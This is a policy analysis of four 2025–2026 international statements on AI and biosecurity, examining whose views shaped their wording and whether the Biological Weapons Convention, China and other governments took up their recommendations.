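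The four texts contain wording that fits each of these methods. INHR's tenth recommendation could be a softened and narrowed version of an earlier proposal. The condition on screening in the NTI–CACDA text could have secured agreement to the word "mandatory". NTI put its recommended actions in a document that the signatories did not have to endorse. Someone may have dropped open models from the joint statement.

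Other bodies deal with disagreement by adding a caveat to the whole document. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence described its final report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. After a closed workshop in Singapore in December 2024, Concordia AI published a summary of "some common views" that it said participants did not necessarily endorse in full. INHR's text has a similar caveat. These caveats let organisers keep more substantive points, because participants don't have to accept all of them, but they also make each participant's influence harder to trace, since a named participant may have opposed any given point.

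INHR's use of "consider" could reflect uncertainty rather than bargaining. Carter and colleagues were also cautious in the 2023 report that proposed NTI's forum, although they took sole responsibility for its recommendations and so had no large group to satisfy. They left open whether developers should restrict some biological tools to legitimate users and how far this would prevent beneficial work. They recommended that scientists and funders "reevaluate" norms of open release for some tools, but did not say what the new norms should be.

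### What the conveners already wanted

The participants' influence is a weaker explanation for a forum's recommendations if the convener had called for the same measures before they joined. NTI's record is the easiest to check. In 2023 Carter and colleagues recommended safeguards for AI models, a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen, and customer checks by other laboratory services. They reported that no country required screening at the time.

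The NTI–CACDA joint statement also resembles NTI's later agenda. According to NTI (2025), it held a meeting in Amsterdam in 2025 on DNA synthesis screening, safeguards for AIxBio and the risks of mirror life. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise because they are built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. The joint statement includes a separate call for action on each subject. It also uses the terms "guardrails" and "AIxBio capabilities" found in NTI's 2025 texts, which suggests that NTI supplied at least some of the language. Jaime Yassif, who co-signed the statement, had co-written the 2023 report.

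NTI's agenda does not explain the focus on non-state actors or the condition on screening, so these are the most likely effects of working with CACDA. Carter and colleagues recommended legal requirements for screening without referring to existing practices. They also did not limit the threat to non-state actors, and some of their interviewees worried that automated laboratories could contribute to a state's weapons programme. CACDA may not have asked for either feature, but if NTI chose milder wording because it expected objections, Chinese participation still changed the text.

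The London scientists' series also had an agenda before 2026. Participants at its first meeting, in Oxford, called for mandatory registration and third-party audits of advanced models (IDAIS, 2023), so the 2026 participants' preference for binding rules was not new. The earlier statements were mostly about AI risks in general and contain less about open-weight models and synthesis screening.

### Expertise and timing

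INHR's recommendations reflect the methods of the military and diplomatic experts in its dialogue. It recommends that governments run "red teams" to look for ways to misuse a model and "blue teams" to fix the weaknesses. Governments would also appoint official contacts and share information on threats to support counterterrorism.

AI scientists dominated the London meeting, and their statement has the most detail on how to build a safer model. It covers filtering data before training, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, checking users' identities and detecting misuse with automated classifiers. NTI and CACDA, which work on arms control and biosecurity, wrote mostly about laboratories, DNA orders and training people.

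Participants' professions predict the contents of the recommendations better than their nationalities do. Chinese participants had some part in the INHR, NTI–CACDA and London texts, but one of these makes a tentative recommendation about open models, another doesn't mention them, and the third makes a specific technical request about them.

How certain the statements sound depends most on when they were written. In July 2025 NTI's signatories described AI that could design the whole genome of a virus as a future possibility. Two months later, scientists announced the bacteriophages designed with Evo. By April 2026 the London scientists could write that AI models had "already generated novel viable organisms". Their greater certainty need not mean that they were more alarmist by temperament than NTI's signatories.

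Timing explains less about which forums discussed open models. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This gave forums a good reason to discuss open models, and INHR did so a month later. But NTI and CACDA also published their text after the update, so timing does not explain why they did not discuss them.

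The update may have influenced the London text more directly, because Bengio leads the report and helped start the London series. The update found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. The London scientists described current safeguards as "fragile and routinely bypassed".

### Copying between texts

Forums also borrow recommendations from one another. The *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (June 2024) lists NTI's six recommendations from 2023 almost word for word and credits NTI. It was written by a working group of the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries. Someone who read only this statement might think the ideas came from the group's members, although five authors had written them for NTI.

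Some phrases are too common to attribute to any one forum. For example, NTI's signatories and the London scientists both wrote of a raised ceiling, but participants at a Washington roundtable in June 2025, the month before NTI published its statement, had already described the risk in much the same way, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The London scientists' idea of tiered oversight, modelled on laboratory safety levels, also resembles the data access levels that participants proposed after the Spirit of Asilomar.

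INHR's footnote on the Tianjin guidelines is the clearest reference to one participant's work in any of the four texts. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres both helped develop the guidelines and endorsed INHR's text, so either could have suggested the footnote. INHR could also have found the wording itself, because the Global Health Security Agenda had already praised the guidelines in 2024 for preventing "misuse of bioscience research without hindering beneficial outcomes", and INHR used the same eight words. Both documents link to the same copy of the guidelines on the Johns Hopkins centre's website.

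### Drafts, dissents and participants' accounts

Successive drafts would be much better evidence than any of these comparisons. If an early draft of INHR's text had proposed limits on open models and a later one only asked governments to consider them, readers would know that someone had softened it, and margin comments might show who. No earlier draft of any of the four texts appears to be public, nor does any dissenting opinion or participant's account of an argument over wording. INHR's caveat allows for disagreement but does not identify any. NTI and CACDA reported "significant agreement", which is less than complete, but did not describe where participants differed.

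INHR changed its list of endorsers between versions, but the 20 recommendations are the same except for a stray comma removed from number 12. Adding two endorsers and losing the only Russian one therefore did not change the recommendations. The comparison does not show what any of these three organisations thought of the text, or what changes other endorsers may have made before the first version.

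NTI also did not change the wording of its statement when it added three signatories after July 2025, so one of the four Chinese signatories and one of the eight from lower-income countries endorsed a finished text. Some of the original 40 may have done so too, since NTI has not said who drafted the statement.

A statement can also omit something a signatory wants. Cassidy Nelson signed NTI's statement, which does not mention the BWC. According to UNIDIR, Nelson urged BWC members that December to create a scientific advisory mechanism and to make AI and the life sciences its first subject. Members were already negotiating the mechanism, so INHR's similar recommendation may have been influenced more by those talks, and by INHR's location in Geneva, than by any endorser.

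### The influence of each group

Chinese institutions clearly influenced the joint statement, because NTI could not have published it without CACDA's agreement. They also plausibly influenced particular phrases, most likely the focus on non-state actors and the condition on screening. Chinese scientists helped draft the London text, so their influence there is plausible too. Data filtering would let developers keep releasing open-weight models, which suits Chinese companies, but AI scientists of any nationality might propose it. The Tianjin footnote makes some Chinese influence on INHR's text plausible. NTI's 2025 statement shows no visible influence from its Chinese signatories.

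CACDA did not comment on open models, but two months later Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a request for safeguards on them. CACDA's silence therefore does not represent a general Chinese position.

Scientists from lower-income countries had no visible influence on any of the four texts. Their representatives and allies elsewhere have asked for computing power, a share of the benefits, a say over the rules, and training designed for the Global South, as Julius Trajano recommended to UNIDIR. None of the texts contains a commitment to provide these things. INHR's first recommendation is for each government to train its own workforce. NTI and CACDA's joint training is for future biosecurity leaders, with no mention of poorer countries.

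The closest match is the London scientists' request that governments pay particular attention to regions with weak biosecurity. They reasoned that gaps there create "shared vulnerabilities", which appeals to everyone's safety rather than to fairness. The four founders of the series work in Canada, China and the United States. NTI's statement, which had seven signatories from lower-income countries when it came out, contains no such request.

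The comparison with 2023 counts just as much against the idea that including a group puts its concerns into the text. None of the interviewees whom Carter and colleagues named worked in a lower-income country, yet they warned that limits on access could fall hardest on researchers in such countries, and they called for ways to control access "equitably". That concern is missing from the 2025 statement, but the statement recommends no limits, so there was less reason to discuss who would bear them.

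Wider participation might change what a forum discusses more than how it words its recommendations. The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes an AI safety meeting where many participants, particularly those from the Global South, were most concerned about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Participants could not agree on which harms to put first. A convener who chooses biological catastrophe as the topic in advance makes that decision for them.

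Open-science advocates plausibly had a weak influence on the recommendations. INHR wanted governments to study the benefits of open release as well as the risks, and to weigh any mandates against the danger of suppressing innovation. The London scientists wanted developers to publish open-source versions of their filtering methods. An advocate of openness would welcome all of this, but so would an AI company or a Chinese developer of open models. No prominent opponent of release limits is known to have helped write either text. Others could have made the same arguments, since academics had told Carter and colleagues in 2023 that any restrictions would need careful weighing. None of the four texts includes the protein designers' main demand, a presumption in favour of openness.

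Researchers who doubt the size of the risk had no visible influence on the recommendations. NTI's signatories conceded some uncertainty and technical difficulty, but people who fear the risk also concede these, so this doesn't show skeptical influence. The 2023 report acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, but none of the four later texts does. The Federation of American Scientists reported such a disagreement after its roundtable, for which it did not need every participant's signature.

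A skeptic might have changed how the London scientists summarized the evidence. They wrote that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps of laboratory work". This fits the large trial of novices held that summer, but they did not mention the trial's main result, that AI made no visible difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

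## International uptake of the recommendations

None of the four texts binds anyone, so their effect depends on what officials, companies and researchers do with them afterwards. Uptake has five grades. Take a recommendation that DNA suppliers screen their orders:

- Circulated: officials receive the text, perhaps at a side event during a treaty meeting.
- Cited: somebody outside the forum names the text in a document.
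- Echoed in official language: a minister or UN official calls for screening in similar terms.
- Adopted as policy: a government requires screening, or a treaty meeting formally recommends it.
- Enforced: inspectors check suppliers and penalise those that do not screen.

An echo ranks above a citation because it comes from an official, but it is weaker evidence of influence because the official may have got the idea elsewhere. Even when a recommended policy is adopted, the forum that recommended it may have had no influence. The best evidence of influence is a credit in the official text. Without one, the policy should at least be newer than the recommendation and share a distinctive feature with it.

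Forums also take ideas from governments. INHR adapted its definition of a general-purpose AI model from the EU's AI Act and used the World Health Organization's definitions of biosafety and biosecurity. So if a government used the same definitions, that would not show that INHR had influenced it.

Uptake has been slight by these standards. Neither the BWC's members nor China is known to have adopted a measure that credits any of the four texts.

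### Two launches in Geneva

NTI took its statement to Geneva in August 2025, a month after publishing it. It arranged a 90-minute lunchtime event alongside a session of the BWC working group, in which states are negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) lists three speakers: Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Nikki Teran, the former NTI consultant.

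INHR had 45 minutes to present its 20 recommendations, at 9 a.m. on the last day of the working group's December session. The panel included Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Ravi Panwar of the United Services Institution of India. According to UNODA (2025), it also included organisations that did not endorse the text, though the only organisation on the programme missing from INHR's list of endorsers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

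Both texts were therefore circulated. The UN also hosts a copy of INHR's recommendations, but hosting a side event's papers does not mean endorsing them. Delegates had many other events to attend that week, as UNODA's programme lists 17 side events over the five days, at least four of them about AI.

At the two panels, Bobadoye, Tse, Zhang and Panwar had a more visible part in promoting the texts than anyone from China or a lower-income country is known to have had in writing them. A convener may choose such speakers because diplomats from many countries will attend, and a speaker can draw attention to a text without having helped write it.

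Any delegation can cite a forum in a working paper without asking the others. Some of the 44 working papers submitted to the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025 may cite one, but CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) does not mention any that do. When the working group met again in August 2026, Iran had submitted the only working paper by the opening day, on attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

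### Scientific advice for the treaty

INHR's request that governments consider a source of scientific advice for the BWC looks like the recommendation most likely to be adopted, because states have already negotiated most of the details of such a source. But states had the idea before INHR did, having decided at the treaty's 2022 review conference to develop a mechanism to assess new science and advise members. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes that decision. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) also supported an independent advisory body, five months before INHR published its text.

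The proposed mechanism would have an open-ended group, in which every member could take part, and a smaller committee to write the reports. In August 2026 delegates provisionally agreed that the open-ended group would report to members every year, and that temporary working groups could study particular topics. AIxBio would be an obvious topic for a working group, which could then give the forums a regular place to send evidence.

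Some advice on designing the mechanism differs from the forums' own practice. At an event UNIDIR (2026) organised during the August session, speakers with experience of other scientific bodies said that recording dissent in a final report can be more useful than hiding it. None of the four AIxBio texts records any dissent. States have not settled the matter. A year earlier, they discussed what "consensus" should mean in the mechanism's reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

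The clearest echoes of the forums in the BWC are in speeches. Opening the August 2026 session, the working group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, pointed to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. He said the convergence of AI and biology was creating security challenges as well as opportunities. In December, António Guterres told the group that new technology was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, and that their destructive potential was greater than ever (The Brussels Times). The forums had made both points. In the published accounts, neither man credited a forum, and Meyer cited the research itself, which he could have learned about from news coverage.

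### How consensus limits adoption

The working group needs consensus on the whole report as well as on each paragraph, and agreement on a paragraph lapses if delegates don't adopt the whole report. A dispute about trade sanctions can therefore block paragraphs on scientific advice that a government supports. Meyer set aside several of the hardest disputes, including one over the role of consensus itself, so that work on the rest could continue.

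CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States was the only delegation not to accept wording on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts. It also resisted letting donors that are not members of the treaty, such as the EU, pay into a fund for international cooperation.

The Tianjin guidelines show how a nongovernmental text can lose support once states negotiate over it. They are older than the AIxBio forums and are not about AI, but they have got further in the BWC than any AIxBio text, because the working group's draft report names them. At the 2022 review conference, the United States wanted members to endorse them. By December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning other guidelines, which CBW Events (2025) described as a reminder that domestic political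 change affects positions in the BWC. In August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence about them. Iran wanted members only to "take note" of the guidelines. China pointed out that an earlier draft had said "endorse", and said it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

The Johns Hopkins centre helped develop the guidelines, but this did not secure the American government's support four years later, after the government had changed its position.

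The same passage of the draft could have added AI to the treaty's language on responsible science. In a collection from UNIDIR (2026), one expert noted that the guidelines mostly address laboratory scientists and wanted voluntary codes of conduct to cover "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology" too. Delegates cannot agree on which verb to use for the existing guidelines, so they may be slow to extend them to these professionals.

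Requiring consensus also causes delays. The working group closed in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The following Monday, the annual meeting of member states opened and closed on the same day because of Russia's procedural objections. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. South Africa, speaking for the African members, warned that failing to discuss substantive matters could reduce confidence in the treaty.

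The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because the next one is not due until 2032. If treaty members do not act in 2027, advice that forums wrote in 2025 could be seven years old before they do. Some individual delegates have begun to talk about moving the work to another forum.

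An advantage of consensus is that a rule accepted by the United States, China, Russia and Iran would have an authority that no forum can give it, and governments would find it harder to dismiss as someone else's idea.

Practical tools avoid much of this difficulty. In December 2025 IBBIS, the biosecurity foundation, launched an online map of DNA suppliers, their screening practices and the laws that apply to them, with data from more than 70 countries. UNIDIR presented the map again at its August event, along with IBBIS's open-source screening software and a RAND index that rates the risks of biological AI tools. Suppliers can use the software, and ministries can consult the map, without waiting for other countries. Showing the tools to delegates counts only as circulation, and UNIDIR did not report how many suppliers or governments use them. But the map would help a government follow INHR's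 advice on screening more than another statement would.

### China

China has adopted policies on some of the forums' main concerns, but judging by the dates, the forums probably had little influence on them. Zhida He, Xia Hu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory summarise the rules in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires biotechnology developers to classify their projects by risk and bars individuals from owning certain biological equipment, with fines of up to 10 million yuan. The law predates the first proposal for an AIxBio forum by two years.

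The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260, is a more likely candidate. It lists the loss of control over knowledge and capabilities related to biological and other weapons as a risk. It also sorts AI applications into five risk levels and puts those that design pathogens in the top levels. The committee published it in September 2025, two months after NTI's statement, so the statement could have influenced it. However, NTI's signatories had not proposed risk levels, and Concordia AI did not join the committee's working group until the following spring. The London scientists recommended tiered oversight seven months after the framework came out, so any influence between the two texts on this point went from the Chinese framework to the London statement.

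Zhida He and colleagues list no Chinese rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but their summary is only a few paragraphs long and may have left one out. They support mandatory screening. They cite the London scientists for recommending international coordination on screening, but for making it mandatory they credit an open letter from leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

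Their paper is the clearest Chinese citation of any of the four texts. It describes the London recommendations on preventing misuse and cites the scientists' warning to explain why the laboratory tested the safeguards of leading AI models. The laboratory has state backing, so its citation matters more than one from an ordinary university group. But the paper is not government policy. The laboratory had also been a partner in the previous meeting of the London series, in Shanghai, so the statement had not spread far beyond people who already knew its organisers.

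#### The World AI Conference

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and official representatives came from more than 100 countries and international organisations. The chair's 15-point statement (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026) does not mention biological weapons, pathogens or DNA synthesis.

The closest passage calls on countries to prevent terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and to set up emergency response mechanisms. Three months earlier, the London scientists had also focused on non-state attackers. But diplomats have discussed terrorism for decades, and the chair credited no forum. Another passage warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and says AI developers should build in guardrails. That is closer to the London scientists' concerns about cyberattacks than to anything they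 wrote about biology.

The chair also called open source and openness "vital pathways" to inclusive AI and wanted countries to respect companies' independent choices. The word "responsible" in the passage leaves some room for safeguards, but a Chinese developer could still read the passage as support for releasing its models. The passage does not mention filtering biological data.

The conference reached governments that the AIxBio forums have not. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, and countries signed an agreement to create a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization to help developing countries build and govern AI. Anyone who wants those governments to adopt biosecurity measures may need to persuade this organization, whose stated aims don't include biosecurity.

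#### A shared author

Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report on global AI safety for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 that names biological misuse among the dangers. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*). So Chinese companies missing from the AIxBio lists were willing to contribute to a document that covers the subject, at least when a Chinese institution organised it and biology was one topic among many.

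At most, the report repeats ideas from the forums. Zeng, who has signed statements from both NTI and the London series, could have brought those ideas into the report, or he could have joined the forums because he already held them. The forums' influence on officials is also unclear. China's AI regulator raised AIxBio risks in September 2026, but Anthropic and Google reported misuse of their own models the same month.

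### India, Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America

Governments from these regions have been active in the BWC, but mostly on other questions. India wants any verification arrangements to apply equally to all members. India and Norway led the talks on sanctions and trade restrictions. Niger proposed that scientific experts be chosen to reflect "equitable geographical representation", and many delegations agreed. A Brazilian chairs the working group, and Peru led the talks on how members share information about their own biological activities. These priorities are closer to what scientists from lower-income countries have asked for, such as access and a say over the rules, than to anything in the four AIxBio texts.

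The working group also brings in more people from these countries than the AIxBio forums do. A sponsorship programme paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August 2026, four times the number of signatories from lower-income countries on NTI's statement. But when the chair divided the work among parallel small groups, some of the smaller delegations told CBW Events privately that they could not follow every group. Several have only one person available most of the time.

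Regional work on biosecurity is growing, but it focuses less on AI. Kenya and UNODA held the first African conference on the BWC in November 2025. Two weeks later the RSIS NTS Centre, a research centre in Singapore, presented reports in Geneva on biosecurity in Southeast Asia and on sharing information under the treaty. UNODA's descriptions of these events do not mention AI. The description of the Geneva event says that many countries struggle even with the treaty's existing requests for information, because they lack awareness, coordination and technical capacity. A ministry in that position is unlikely to act on INHR's recommendation to test advanced AI models. Naming an official contact point, which INHR also recommends, would take far less work.

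The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) record does not show whether India, Nigeria, the African Union or governments in Southeast Asia and Latin America have used the forums' advice at home. Evidence of that would be in national AI strategies, biosecurity laws and regional health plans. A government could use the advice in any of these without mentioning it at BWC meetings in Geneva, so the record is not enough to conclude that there has been no uptake in these regions.

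One general reason to expect low uptake is that many countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, and these countries have fewer officials whose job is to read an AIxBio statement. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while about 100 countries belonged to none.

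### The US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. NTI published Nathan Paxton's appeal to them on 24 September, the day of the first meeting. That was too late to change the agenda, although NTI may have raised AI and bioweapons privately beforehand.

The United States announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. After the second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

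None of these outcomes is specific to biology, and it is unclear whether the leaders discussed biology. "Joint guardrails" could cover models that help design pathogens, or only military systems. American and Chinese experts had prepared the NTI–CACDA statement for this kind of opportunity, but there is no evidence that it was taken up in the talks.

The incident channel somewhat resembles INHR's recommendation that governments name contact points for AIxBio and share information about threats, but this is at best weak evidence that the governments adopted it. Rival governments have set up hotlines since the Cold War, so the United States and China did not need a forum to suggest one. The channel would still be useful for biosecurity if either side used it to report a biological incident involving AI.

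### Did broader forums do better?

The table sets out the highest grade that public evidence supports for each text, with the Tianjin guidelines for comparison.

| Text | Published | Who was behind it | Highest grade of uptake | Official text that credits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin guidelines | 2021 | Chinese and American centres, worldwide network of academies | Cited; states dispute the wording | Draft BWC report |
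| NTI statement | July 2025 | 43 signatories, including four from China and eight from lower-income countries | Circulated | None known |
| INHR recommendations | December 2025 | Experts from 13 countries; 14 endorsers at launch | Circulated | None known |
| NTI–CACDA statement | February 2026 | One American and one Chinese signatory | None known beyond publication | None known |
| London statement | April 2026 | Mostly AI scientists | Cited by a Chinese laboratory | None known |

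The general echoes in speeches are not in the table, because nothing ties them to one text rather than another.

The Tianjin guidelines are the only text that a draft treaty document names. They came from the broadest effort, with a worldwide network behind it, which may be why they did best, but either of two other advantages could also explain the difference. The guidelines are at least four years older than any of the other texts. They also had a government behind them from the beginning, since China had proposed a code of conduct to BWC members before they existed.

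The newer texts show no sign that broader participation increases uptake. The London scientists came mainly from one profession, yet their statement is the only one of the four with a documented citation from an institution close to a government. The NTI–CACDA statement, which had only two signatories, has had the least uptake. Both came from small or specialised groups, but the London statement did better because the scientists already had a partner in Shanghai that did related research.

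NTI's statement and INHR's recommendations make the fairest comparison, because their conveners presented them to the same working group within four months of each other. INHR's text is much more detailed and recommends something the treaty's members were already negotiating. NTI's has more signatories from lower-income countries. Both received the same grade. Because there are so few cases, and several institutions were behind more than one text, a real advantage for broader forums could easily go unnoticed.

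All four AIxBio texts are also very new. NTI's is 17 months old and the London statement is less than eight months old. Governments often take longer than that to draft a law, let alone enforce it, so the lack of enforcement provides almost no evidence of how good the advice is.

#### Other causes

Companies may have influenced governments and researchers more than the forums have. Zhida He and colleagues cited the letter from company leaders in support of mandatory screening, and Paxton relied on company reports when he appealed to two presidents. Unlike a forum, a company can describe what its own users did and add a safeguard to its own products within a day.

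Domestic politics can also produce initiatives that no forum requested. In 2025 the United States encouraged other countries to join an American-led effort to use AI to verify compliance with the BWC, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A senior State Department official came to Geneva that December for an event about it. None of the four AIxBio texts had proposed such a system. The idea received more political attention than the forums' texts because the US president was interested in it, although many of its details were unresolved.

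Chesterman argues that international institutions rarely change much without a crisis, and that a few governments and companies with different incentives make the most important decisions about advanced AI. On this view, the make-up of a forum may matter less than its organisers hope. Even a forum that included every country could have no effect, because none of its members could order a company to hold back a model. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the rapid agreement to protect the ozone layer.

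Broad participation could still become more valuable in the BWC. If members create the scientific mechanism with Niger's wording, they will have to find experts from every region who can assess AI and biology. Conveners who had worked for years with scientists in Nigeria, India or Argentina would be much better placed to suggest people than those whose participants all work in a few rich countries. The scientists they had worked with would also be much better placed to be chosen.
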